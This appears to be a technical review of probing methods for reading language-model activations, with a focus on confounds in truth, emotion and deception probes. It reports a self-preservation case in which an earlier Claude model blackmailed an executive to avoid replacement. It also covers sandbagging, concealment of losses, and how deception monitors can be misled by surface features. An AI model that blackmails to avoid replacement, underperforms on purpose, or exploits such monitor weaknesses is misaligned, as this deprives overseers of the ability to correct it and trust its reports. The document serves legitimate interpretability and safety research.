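In their main experiment, Haller and colleagues tested whether true and false statements remain separable when their wording becomes unusual. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They retrained the probes on each version, so a fall in AUROC can't come from applying a probe trained on the original wording to altered text.

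They measured how unusual the statements were by *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability that the model assigns to token uᵢ given the preceding tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

Truth probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements, but their AUROC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order raised the statements' perplexity. The other datasets and most of the other models showed the same pattern, although the drop was very small in Gemma-3 4B. The decline was no less steep when the test included only questions that Llama had answered correctly. Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on how closely a statement resembles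 their training data.

Some of the changes may also have made the facts harder to identify. A typo in a city's name can obscure which city the statement is about, and a model that can't identify the city can't determine whether the statement is true. Translation lowered the AUROC more than its effect on perplexity would predict, but the researchers used machine translation, whose errors could make some labels wrong. Neither problem affects the Yoda sentences much, because they keep the original words.

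Even on the original wording, a high AUROC may reflect surface features as well as truth. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examines a version of TruthfulQA, one of the datasets Haller and colleagues used, in which each question has one true and one false answer. A classifier given only surface features picked the true answer about 68.5% of the time in random sets of 408 questions. In a set of the same size that excluded the questions whose surface features most revealed the answer, it did so 51.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

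There are competing explanations of why truth probes work. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that models learn to recognise kinds of speaker. Reliable sources share features of style and content, so a model can infer that a speaker is generally truthful and apply this to new topics. In support, they found that a probe could predict whether a model's answer would be truthful before the model wrote it. If this explanation is right, a truth probe would detect the type of speaker and could fail when a reliable-sounding speaker makes a mistake.

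*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how a linear representation of truth can arise without correlations between individual tokens and truth. A small model trained on artificial data first memorised facts and then developed such a representation. Large models trained on ordinary text may still use those correlations as well.

Comparing the directions of truth probes gives only limited evidence of how general they are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites a finding by Azizian and colleagues that the cosine similarity between probes for different tasks correlates only moderately (0.59) with how well a probe trained on one task works on the other, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation. One reason the correlation isn't higher is that cosine similarity treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more along some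 directions than others.

### Emotion words and described situations

A direction labelled "afraid" could respond to the word "afraid", to any frightening situation, or to both. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get each emotion's direction, they averaged the activations over its stories from the 50th token onwards and subtracted the average across all emotions. They had found that unrelated features affected some scores, so they also removed directions that accounted for much of the variation in emotionally neutral text.

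The resulting vectors are associated with emotion words. Adding the "desperate" vector, for example, makes the model more likely to produce the words "desperate" and "urgent". To test whether the vectors also respond to situations, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a user's dog has died after fourteen years. They measured activations just before the model's reply, and each vector generally matched the message written for it.

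Some of the messages contain other emotional language. The message for guilt ends with "I feel terrible", and in the message for anger the user says they want to scream. Each emotion has only one message, so it is also hard to tell which detail caused a high score.

In a stricter test, the researchers kept almost every word the same and changed a number. A user says he feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, especially just before the reply.

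Neither number is an emotion word, and the user's words are cheerful in both versions, so emotional vocabulary can't explain the difference. The model has to combine the number with the name of the drug. It might work out that the dose is dangerous, or it might have learned the association from texts about overdoses. The vector could also represent danger more than fear, since the two usually occur together in stories. A message about a danger that excites someone, such as a climber enjoying a risky ascent, would help distinguish the two.

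The layer also affects whether a vector tracks words or their meaning. When a user said that they were *not* feeling an emotion, early layers responded to the emotion word almost as strongly as if the user had said they felt it. By the late layers, the response to the negated version had fallen close to zero. In another test, the user described a marriage as going either "good" or "hard", then announced an anniversary party in identical words. Responses in early layers differed mainly at the changed word, while in later layers the difference continued into the shared text about the party. A probe on an early layer could therefore detect emotional vocabulary even if a probe on a later layer of the same model did not.

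### Whose emotion the vectors track

These controls show that the later vectors respond to described situations, but not that the model has the emotion. The "terrified" vector was active while the model processed a message from a user who said they felt great, so it wasn't tracking the user's stated mood. The vectors also respond to characters in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret these vectors as representing whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text.

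Measurements in conversations support this interpretation. In eight messages chosen so that a suitable reply would have a different tone from the user's, scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with scores just before the model's reply (0.11). Scores just before the reply correlated more strongly with scores during the reply (0.87) than scores at the end of the user's message did (0.59). A high score before the reply may therefore reflect the tone the model is about to produce.

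The researchers also looked for an emotional state that persists when a speaker discusses something else. They created dialogues in which speakers expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about an unrelated, neutral topic, and trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions each speaker had. On held-out dialogues, the probe's accuracy was 76% for hidden emotions and 39% for speakers on a neutral topic, compared with about 7% for guessing.

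A description of the speaker's emotion preceded every dialogue, so the probe could have detected traces of that description, much as a deception probe can detect an instruction to lie. When Sofroniew and colleagues ran the emotion probe on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training data. The model might still represent a lasting emotional state in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or it might retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier text when needed.

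In one test scenario, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs to avoid being replaced. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and the "calm" vector lowered it to 0%. This is stronger evidence that the model uses whatever the vectors represent than a classification score would be. But it doesn't show that the model was desperate in the unsteered runs, because adding a representation of a desperate character could also make the model write what such a character would do.

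Sofroniew and colleagues call such effects "functional emotions" and say that the effects do not imply subjective experience. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) objects that even this term claims too much, because categorising situations and shaping outputs is only a fragment of what emotions do in people and animals. He also notes that human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas Claude's vectors are consistent and distinct. That consistency makes the vectors easy to measure, but we would also expect it if they represented the concepts of emotions. A model needs those concepts to write about a frightened person, whether or not it can be frightened itself.

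## Tests that show what a probe reads

A probe with a high AUROC may detect the intended state, a surface feature, or a distinction that doesn't affect the model's behavior. Researchers can use several tests to distinguish these cases, but each leaves some explanations open.

### Text-only baselines

The easiest test to run needs no access to the model. A researcher trains a classifier on the same texts and labels as the probe, but without the activations, and compares it with the probe on the same test examples. The comparison is most informative on examples whose wording suggests the wrong label, because a classifier that relies on wording should fail on them.

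Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built 220 examples of this kind in *Structured but Silent*. Given a user's request to an AI system with outside tools, one of their probes predicts whether the system has to look something up, another whether it has to process the information (by doing arithmetic, for instance), and a third whether it has to change something in the outside world (by making a booking, for instance). In one misleading query, the user mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the system needs to search live inventory, but the query already contains the answer.

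The probes and baselines were all trained on the same 1,600 ordinary queries. The table shows their accuracy on the misleading queries, where random guessing would give 50%.

| Classifier | Looking up (77 queries) | Processing (70) | Outside change (73) | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 61.0% | 44.3% | 79.5% | 61.8% |
| Counts of words and character sequences | 64.9% | 44.3% | 76.7% | 62.3% |
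| Sentence embeddings (E5) | 55.8% | 55.7% | 75.3% | 62.3% |
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 67.1% | 97.3% | 79.1% |

The probes classified 174 queries correctly and the best baselines 137, a difference too large to be chance. The probes therefore detect something that word counts and this kind of sentence embedding miss. But the misleading wording also lowered the probes' accuracy from 97% on ordinary queries, by 25 points for looking up and 30 points for processing.

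The best result is on outside changes, where the label also depends most directly on wording. Choo and colleagues assigned that label based on the explicit verbs in the query, so "Find a hotel" does not count as a change, even if the user means to book a room afterwards.

A stronger text model would almost certainly match the probes. Before the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 predicted each candidate query's labels from its text alone, and the researchers kept only queries that passed this and other checks. A classifier as capable as Claude should therefore score close to 100%. That score would show that a capable reader can find the answer in the text, but not that the probes rely on surface features. It is still unclear whether the probes beat the weaker baselines by detecting what the request requires or a subtler cue.

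Comparing a probe's decisions with a word counter's on individual examples can help show whether they use the same cues. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of examples (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 95% instead, they are probably using much the same cues.

### Control labels and selectivity

A probe with many weights can memorise its training data instead of detecting a general pattern. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a verb and "quickly" as a number. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only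 by memorising each word's tag.

*Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real tags and 71.2% accurate on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% accurate on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. It could memorise nearly any assignment of tags, so its high accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

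High selectivity doesn't rule out a confound. Suppose a researcher gives each auditing prompt a random label as a control task. No probe can predict the random labels of new prompts, so accuracy on this task is 50%. A probe that detects only the word "conceal" is 100% accurate on the real labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 50 points, the highest possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but this follows only if nothing else in the data correlates with the label.

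Selectivity is an imperfect measure of memorisation too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through prompts reached 74.5% accuracy on a control task with random tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other results in the paper suggested the opposite. This is probably because each random tag depends on the word it belongs to, and activations contain information about that word. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can recover the word from the activations.

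Hewitt and Liang use this dependence to compare layers. Probes on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy on real tags, slightly below the first layer, but had higher selectivity (31.4 points). They suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

A researcher can also tie control labels to a suspected confound. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an activation from some point in a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often from early points than from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which leaves position as the only clue to the label. All 50 probes in the main analysis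 had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

For the auditing data, the same procedure would shuffle labels separately among prompts with and without "conceal". Every prompt with the word is deceptive, so the shuffling would change nothing and the probe would do no better than its control. The test would correctly show that these data cannot distinguish deception from the presence of the word.

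### Scores on off-diagonal examples

A researcher can test for a specific surface feature by training a second probe to predict it from the same activations. If a well-trained linear probe can't detect the feature, a linear deception probe is unlikely to rely on it. A high score is much weaker evidence that the deception probe does rely on it, because models represent layout, language and vocabulary in almost any text, and the deception probe might not use that information.

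A more direct test is to vary the state and the feature separately and see which one moves the deception probe. Let m(s, f) be the probe's average output when the state is present (s = 1) or absent (s = 0) and the feature is present (f = 1) or absent (f = 0). Then

effect of the state = ½ [m(1,1) − m(0,1) + m(1,0) − m(0,0)]

effect of the feature = ½ [m(1,1) − m(1,0) + m(0,1) − m(0,0)]

The two effects sum to m(1,1) − m(0,0). With a fully confounded test set, a researcher can measure only this sum. To separate the effects, she needs off-diagonal examples to measure m(1,0) and m(0,1).

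In Devbunova's results for evaluation prompts, changing a prompt's source from deployment to evaluation raises the share that the standard probe classifies as evaluation by 2 percentage points, and changing the format raises it by 97. For the probe trained on all four sets, the increases are 96 and 3 points. An ordinary test would have given about 99 points, the sum of the two effects, for both probes.

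The honest answers that Gupta and colleagues used supply m(0,1) but not m(1,0), so they can reveal only false alarms.

This test covers only the features the researcher thought to vary. The second probe's 96 points, for example, include any effect of each dataset's style.

### The gain over a text monitor

Developers can already have a language model read transcripts and look for deception, and GPT-4o did this about as well as the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. For monitoring, it is therefore more useful to test how much a probe adds to a model reading transcripts than whether the probe works by itself.

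According to Denamganaï, Parrack and colleagues (2025) measured a "black-to-white boost" by comparing a monitor given the probe's scores with the same monitor without them. They found a weak boost overall, and a negative one on the only dataset where the visible text is enough to determine whether a statement is true.

A probe that is right more often than chance can still make a monitor less accurate. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time and the probe 75%, with independent errors. They disagree on 30% of transcripts, and the monitor is right in three-quarters of those cases. If the monitor adopts the probe's answer in a random half of the disagreements, its accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%. Any improvement in the monitor's accuracy therefore depends on how well it uses the probe's score as well as on what the probe detects.

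A positive boost shows that the monitor did better with the score, but the score could have alerted it to a surface feature it had overlooked. Receiving any score could also make the monitor examine the transcript more carefully. Denamganaï mentions a benchmark, Pando, that controls for a similar problem, in which a tool with access to activations seems to help, but only because it elicits better answers. A simple control is to give the monitor scores from other transcripts, chosen at random. If these help as much as the real scores, the information in the probe's score isn't responsible for the boost.

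Kretschmar and colleagues tested detectors on seven kinds of lie, and every detector failed most on lies that the transcript doesn't reveal, which is where probes should help most.

### The same text in different models

Denamganaï gives a precise definition of what a monitor's input can settle. Let π be one run of a model, including its weights, its text and all its computations. Let A(π) be the set of claims that are true of that run, and X(π) the part of it that the monitor receives, such as the transcript. The claims that an observation x settles are

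A_X(x) = ⋂ { A(π′) : X(π′) = x }

The symbol ⋂ means the claims that all these sets share. An observation settles a claim if the claim is true in every run that could have produced the observation. The transcript settles whether a user asked about trademarks, but not whether the model intends to hide a loss, if models with and without that intention could produce the same transcript.

A probe can also help when the text settles a claim but a real monitor overlooks it. To show that the probe detects something the text does not determine, though, a test must use claims that the text leaves unsettled.

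Denamganaï tested natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes an activation in English and another reconstructs the activation from the description. Each description was scored by how well its reconstruction matched the original activation. The right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat copies of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is not reliably better than chance. Identifying the conversation was thus much easier than telling a true claim about it from a false one. Anyone with the transcript could have checked the changed claims, so the experiment does not test claims about intentions that the transcript leaves open.

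To test for surface-feature confounds, a researcher has to keep the text fixed and change the latent state. Denamganaï proposed three ways to do this but did not try them.

- The researcher can steer a model towards a different persona while it processes an unchanged transcript. A monitor that receives only the text then has to guess. But adding a vector v raises a linear probe's score by w·v at that layer, whether or not the model's state has changed. The researcher needs separate evidence of the change, for instance from what the model goes on to write.
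- She can give the model a hidden instruction and delete it from the monitor's copy of the transcript. This is more natural, but only the monitor's text stays the same. The probe could still detect traces of the instruction in the activations, as in the experiments on instructed lies.
- She can fine-tune models that differ in the state and run them on identical text. No property of the text can then explain a difference in scores.

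The researcher can control for the style of the training documents by training comparison models on documents in the same style that don't involve hiding anything. She can also run all the models on unrelated questions. If the loss-hiding model scores 2.0 points higher than the comparison models on questions about accounts and 1.9 points higher on questions about recipes, most of the difference probably has nothing to do with accounts.

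The number of models matters more than the number of texts. With only two models, almost any difference between them could separate their probe scores, even across a thousand texts. With three deceptive and three honest models, the deceptive ones would get the three highest scores by chance 1 time in 20. With five of each, they would get the five highest 1 time in 252. Even then, the result may depend on how the researcher trained the models. Denamganaï cites a finding that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools work on such models.

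### Untrained and randomised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 10,000 places where nothing is happening and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about 500 will pass by chance.

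A network with random weights is the equivalent of the dead salmon, since it has learned nothing about the property in question. The researcher keeps the architecture, randomises the weights, trains a new probe on the resulting activations, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Here k is the number of randomised networks whose probes score at least as high as the probe on the trained model. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

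*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to sentiment in film reviews. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers were distinguishable. The researchers don't conclude that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since each word's initial vector already contains much of it and random layers preserve it.

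One geography test randomised the later layers of a small model, Pythia-160m, but kept its initial word vectors. The initial vectors of place names predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so training those layers had helped.

In the auditing example, a probe on a randomised network would probably separate the two kinds of prompt, because traces of the word "conceal" can survive random layers. That would show how little processing is needed to predict the labels. A higher score on the trained network would not rule out a confound, though, because training can also make layout, style and topic easier to detect.

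Two probes can have nearly the same accuracy while using different information. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. But its selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo, which suggests that the probe depended much more on word identity in the untrained network.

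*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations as an alternative randomisation that takes little compute. This comparison is uninformative for a linear probe with the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights. Rotating the weights in the same way gives exactly the same scores and penalty, so retraining the probe on rotated activations leaves its accuracy unchanged.

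### Removing a direction

A removal test like the one Harding proposes can help show whether a model uses the information that a probe detects.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical information from the last layer of BERT and measured how well BERT then predicted words. They trained a linear classifier for a property and removed its direction, w, from each activation vector:

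h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The new vector has no component along w, so that classifier no longer works. Other classifiers might still work, so they repeated the step until a new one could do little better than always choosing the most common label. Removing many directions damages any representation, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

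| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
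| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could detect where phrases start and end from BERT's last layer, but removing that information did not harm the final step of word prediction. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still use it in earlier layers. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses the part-of-speech directions.

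The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them. Removing random directions accounts for most of the fall in accuracy from 94% to 7%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, targeted and random removal both reduced accuracy to 4.7%.

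Removing a property can also remove others correlated with it, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed for negation and contradiction. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations had also destroyed other information.

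A model may use information even if removing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two components each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting one component to 0 changes nothing, because the other still copies the input. Setting it to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding a signal can therefore reveal an influence that removal misses.

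### Steering along a direction

In steering, the researcher chooses the length, α, of the vector she adds:

h′ = h + α v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so a researcher has to compare the probe's direction with random directions at the same α. If the probe's direction changes the behaviour in question and random ones don't, the effect depends on the direction and not only on the size of the push.

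Steering along a random direction is a weak control because it barely changes any particular feature. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.016 (1/√4096). A direction for layout or vocabulary would probably also have a larger effect than a random one, so the researcher should steer along the direction of the suspected confound as well, with the same α.

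Even a large steering effect doesn't show which concept the direction represents. In the two-feature calculation with equal noise, a probe trained on confounded data has the direction a + b. Steering along it combines the effects of the state and the word, so either could cause the change in the model's behaviour.

Steering along the direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 matched pairs made several models say more often that they were being tested, but the direction might mainly represent the word "evaluator". The evidence that it represents the model's belief that it is being tested would be more convincing if steering also changed behaviour that follows from that belief but not from the word, such as responses to harmful requests in a model that behaves better under test.

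A probe may still be accurate if steering has no effect, because it may detect a by-product of the state that doesn't itself influence the output.

The table lists the errors that each test can catch. None of them can detect labels that are wrong from the start.

| Test | The probe memorises its data | It detects a suspected surface feature | It detects a feature nobody suspected | The model doesn't use the information |
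|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | no | yes, if the baseline can detect the feature | sometimes | no |
| Control labels | yes | only if the labels depend on the feature | no | no |
| Off-diagonal examples | partly | yes | no | no |
| Gain over a text monitor | no | partly, if the monitor already takes the feature into account | partly, for the same reason | no |
| Same text, different models | yes, with models not used in training | yes, if the feature is in the text | yes, if the feature is in the text | no |
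| Randomised networks | yes | partly, mainly for vocabulary | partly, mainly for vocabulary | no |
| Removal or steering, against random directions | no | only with a separate direction for the feature | no | yes, though backup pathways can hide an effect |

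## Controlling a confound by design and by calculation

A researcher who finds that her deception probe responds to the word "conceal" can build new training data in which the word is no longer correlated with the label, or she can keep her data and subtract the word's effect from the activations. Subtraction takes less effort, but it works only if the data already contain examples in which either the word or deception occurs without the other.

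### Building a crossed dataset

The simplest design is the matched pair, two texts that differ in the state and in as little else as possible. Matching removes differences in topic, length and style, but the texts still differ in whatever produced the difference in state. In the instructed pairs of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, that was the instruction to be dishonest. In a crossed design, each chosen surface feature occurs equally often with both values of the state, which breaks the link between those features and the label.

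In the auditing example, the state is whether the model hides the loss. Suppose the researcher wants to control two surface features: whether the prompt contains the word "conceal" and whether the answer is a table or prose. The state and the two features each have two values, so there are eight cells.

1. She writes the instructions so that no single word gives away the label. "Conceal the loss" and "Don't mention the loss" ask for deception, while "Don't conceal the loss" and "Mention the loss" ask for honesty. "Conceal", "mention" and "don't" then occur equally often with both labels.
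2. She asks for a table in half the prompts of each kind and for prose in the other half.
3. She takes the scenarios from five sources, such as three human writers and two language models. Each source fills all eight cells with 25 examples, which makes 1,000 in total.
4. She runs the model and checks whether each answer really hides or reports the loss. If one doesn't follow the instruction, she replaces it with a new example from the same source and cell.
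5. She trains the probe on four sources and chooses the layer, penalty and threshold using only those four.
6. She tests it on the fifth source, reports the accuracy in each cell, and repeats the process with each of the other sources held out.

| "Conceal" in the prompt | Layout of the answer | Deceptive, training | Honest, training | Deceptive, test | Honest, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | table | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
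| yes | prose | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| no | table | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| no | prose | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

With 25 test examples in a cell and a true accuracy of 84%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Pooling all five rounds gives 125 test examples per cell and lowers the standard error to about 3 points. Testing on a new source matters because a probe can learn phrasing patterns that only its training sources share. Devbunova's probe trained on all four combinations of format and label was never tested on a new source.

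A text-only baseline can check the design. A classifier that counts single words should score close to 50% on the fifth source, but one that counts word pairs should do well, because "don't conceal" reveals the label. The design therefore removes two confounds but not the instruction itself. To separate deception from being told to deceive, the researcher also needs deceptive answers from a model that had a reason to lie but no instruction to, and honest answers from a model that ignored an instruction to lie.

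Each extra two-valued feature doubles the number of cells, so five features and the label would need 64. With more than two or three features, it is easier to assign features such as writing style at random, which makes them independent of the label on average. With 800 training examples, random assignment typically leaves a correlation of about 0.035 between a two-valued style and the label. Unusual combinations of features can also produce strange texts, and if most of these have the same label, strangeness becomes a new confound.

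### Targeted instruction pairs

Changing the instructions can also improve matched pairs. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They kept the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues but varied the instructions, the facts that followed them, the tokens and the layer. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and no other factor accounted for more than 2.7%.

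They then used pairs of instructions, each targeting one of 16 types of deception, such as white lies or concealment. In the bluffing pair, one instruction is for the model to express its uncertainty honestly, and the other is for it to sound certain when it isn't. The table compares the general honest–dishonest pair with the best targeted pair for each dataset.

| Test dataset | General pair | Best targeted pair |
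|---|---|---|
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, repeating such lies when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues found the best pair for each dataset by trying every pair on that dataset, so the average of 0.797 is an upper limit for someone who must choose a pair without labelled examples of the deception she is looking for. Chance also inflates the average. One dataset has only 54 examples, and on a set of that size the best of 16 unrelated, useless probes would average an AUROC of about 0.64. The actual inflation is smaller because many of the probes gave similar scores. A single probe they chose using separate examples also beat the general pair, but by a smaller margin.

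The largest gain came on a dataset that the general probe had ranked backwards. Reversing that probe's sign alone would have raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.626. In one example, the model speaks for the aircraft maker Boeing. The general probe flagged a truthful answer that went against the company's interests, but a probe trained on instructions about outright lies did not. The researchers suggest that the general probe may score the truth as deceptive when a role calls for a lie.

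Because changing the instructions mattered far more than changing the facts, they conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive. But changing an instruction also changes its wording. The white-lie prompt, for example, mentions disappointment and feelings, unlike its honest counterpart. Traces of that wording could produce the same variance, and they acknowledge that the targeted pairs may have helped for reasons unrelated to the type of deception. They also wrote 34 pairs that varied the phrasing without targeting any type. If AUROCs differed as much among those pairs as among the targeted ones, wording would be the more likely explanation.

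### Choosing which parts of the activations to use

Another approach limits the probe to directions that seem likely to generalize to other data, without changing the training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) started with Llama-3.1-8B's activations on 231 role-play answers, 172 of them deceptive. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, starting with the most, and kept the first 100.

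For each component, the researchers gave the language model GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception in other settings, with low ratings for surface cues. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in two separate runs. They trained a new probe on those 19.

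| Test dataset | All activations | 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | Components chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On a third dataset, the original probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement. For the last column, the researchers selected components using labelled test examples but still fitted the weights on role-play data. A probe trained on role-play data can therefore work on sandbagging if someone knows which components to use. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations.

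GPT-5-mini identified some of the useful components. Five components appeared in the label-based selections for more than one dataset. GPT-5-mini gave three of them its top rating, while a random choice of 19 components would include about one of the five. But it gave a 3 to another of the five, which separated talk of illness and leave from talk of projects. A component that looks superficial may still help a probe transfer, or the label-based search may have selected it by chance.

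The improved probe is still too weak to monitor for sandbagging, because it ranks about one pair in three wrongly. Yoo and Skapars used one model, one layer and one training dataset, and did not test whether the chosen components affect the model's behaviour. Selecting components also cannot help when a surface feature and the latent state move the activations along the same component.

### Regressing out a nuisance variable

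*Residualisation* predicts the activations from the nuisance variables and subtracts the prediction. For each example, the researcher records a list c of nuisance variables, such as whether "conceal" appears and how long the answer is, plus a constant 1. These lists form the rows of a matrix C, and the activation vectors form the rows of H.

1. She fits a least-squares regression for every number in the activation vector, B = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀH.
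2. She subtracts the prediction from each example's activations, r = h − Bᵀc.
3. She trains the probe on the residuals r.

The residuals have zero correlation with every nuisance variable over the examples used for the regression. Adding answer length to the probe's inputs does not achieve this. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) explain in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* that extra predictors can only improve a model's fit, and that the resulting accuracy does not show which information produced it.

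The two-feature calculation shows what the subtraction removes. There, h = y_A a + y_B b + noise, where y_A is the state and y_B the word, each +1 or −1. Let ρ be the average of y_A y_B, which is 0 in a crossed design and 1 when the two always agree. Regressing h on y_B gives the coefficient b + ρa, which is the word's own effect plus the part of the state's effect that goes with the word. The residual is

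r = h − y_B(b + ρa) = (y_A − ρy_B)a + noise

The residuals no longer contain the word's own effect, b, but they have also lost some of the state's effect. The difference between the deceptive and honest averages along a is 1 − ρ² times its original size. The table also gives a probe's accuracy on the residuals when a = (1, 0) and the noise has variance 1.

| Examples in which word and state agree | ρ | Share of the state's difference left | Accuracy on residuals |
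|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (crossed) | 0 | 100% | 84% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% | 62% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% | 50% |

When word and state agree in 90% of examples, half of the remaining difference comes from the 10% where they disagree. The state's effect shrinks to 0.2 in the examples that agree and grows to 1.8 in those that don't. A result from 1,000 examples would therefore depend heavily on 100 of them.

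The probe can still be useful despite its low accuracy on residuals. In this example, its weights do not respond to the word, so it is right 84% of the time on the original activations, as often as a probe from a crossed design. If the effects of the state and the word overlap, the weights may still respond to the word, and only off-diagonal test examples can reveal that. Ordinary regression also removes only differences in averages, so if activations are more scattered for long answers than for short ones, a non-linear probe can still detect length.

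### Erasing a feature from the activations

Residualisation requires the values of the nuisance variables for every new example, whereas concept erasure learns one fixed transformation that the researcher can apply to any activation vector.

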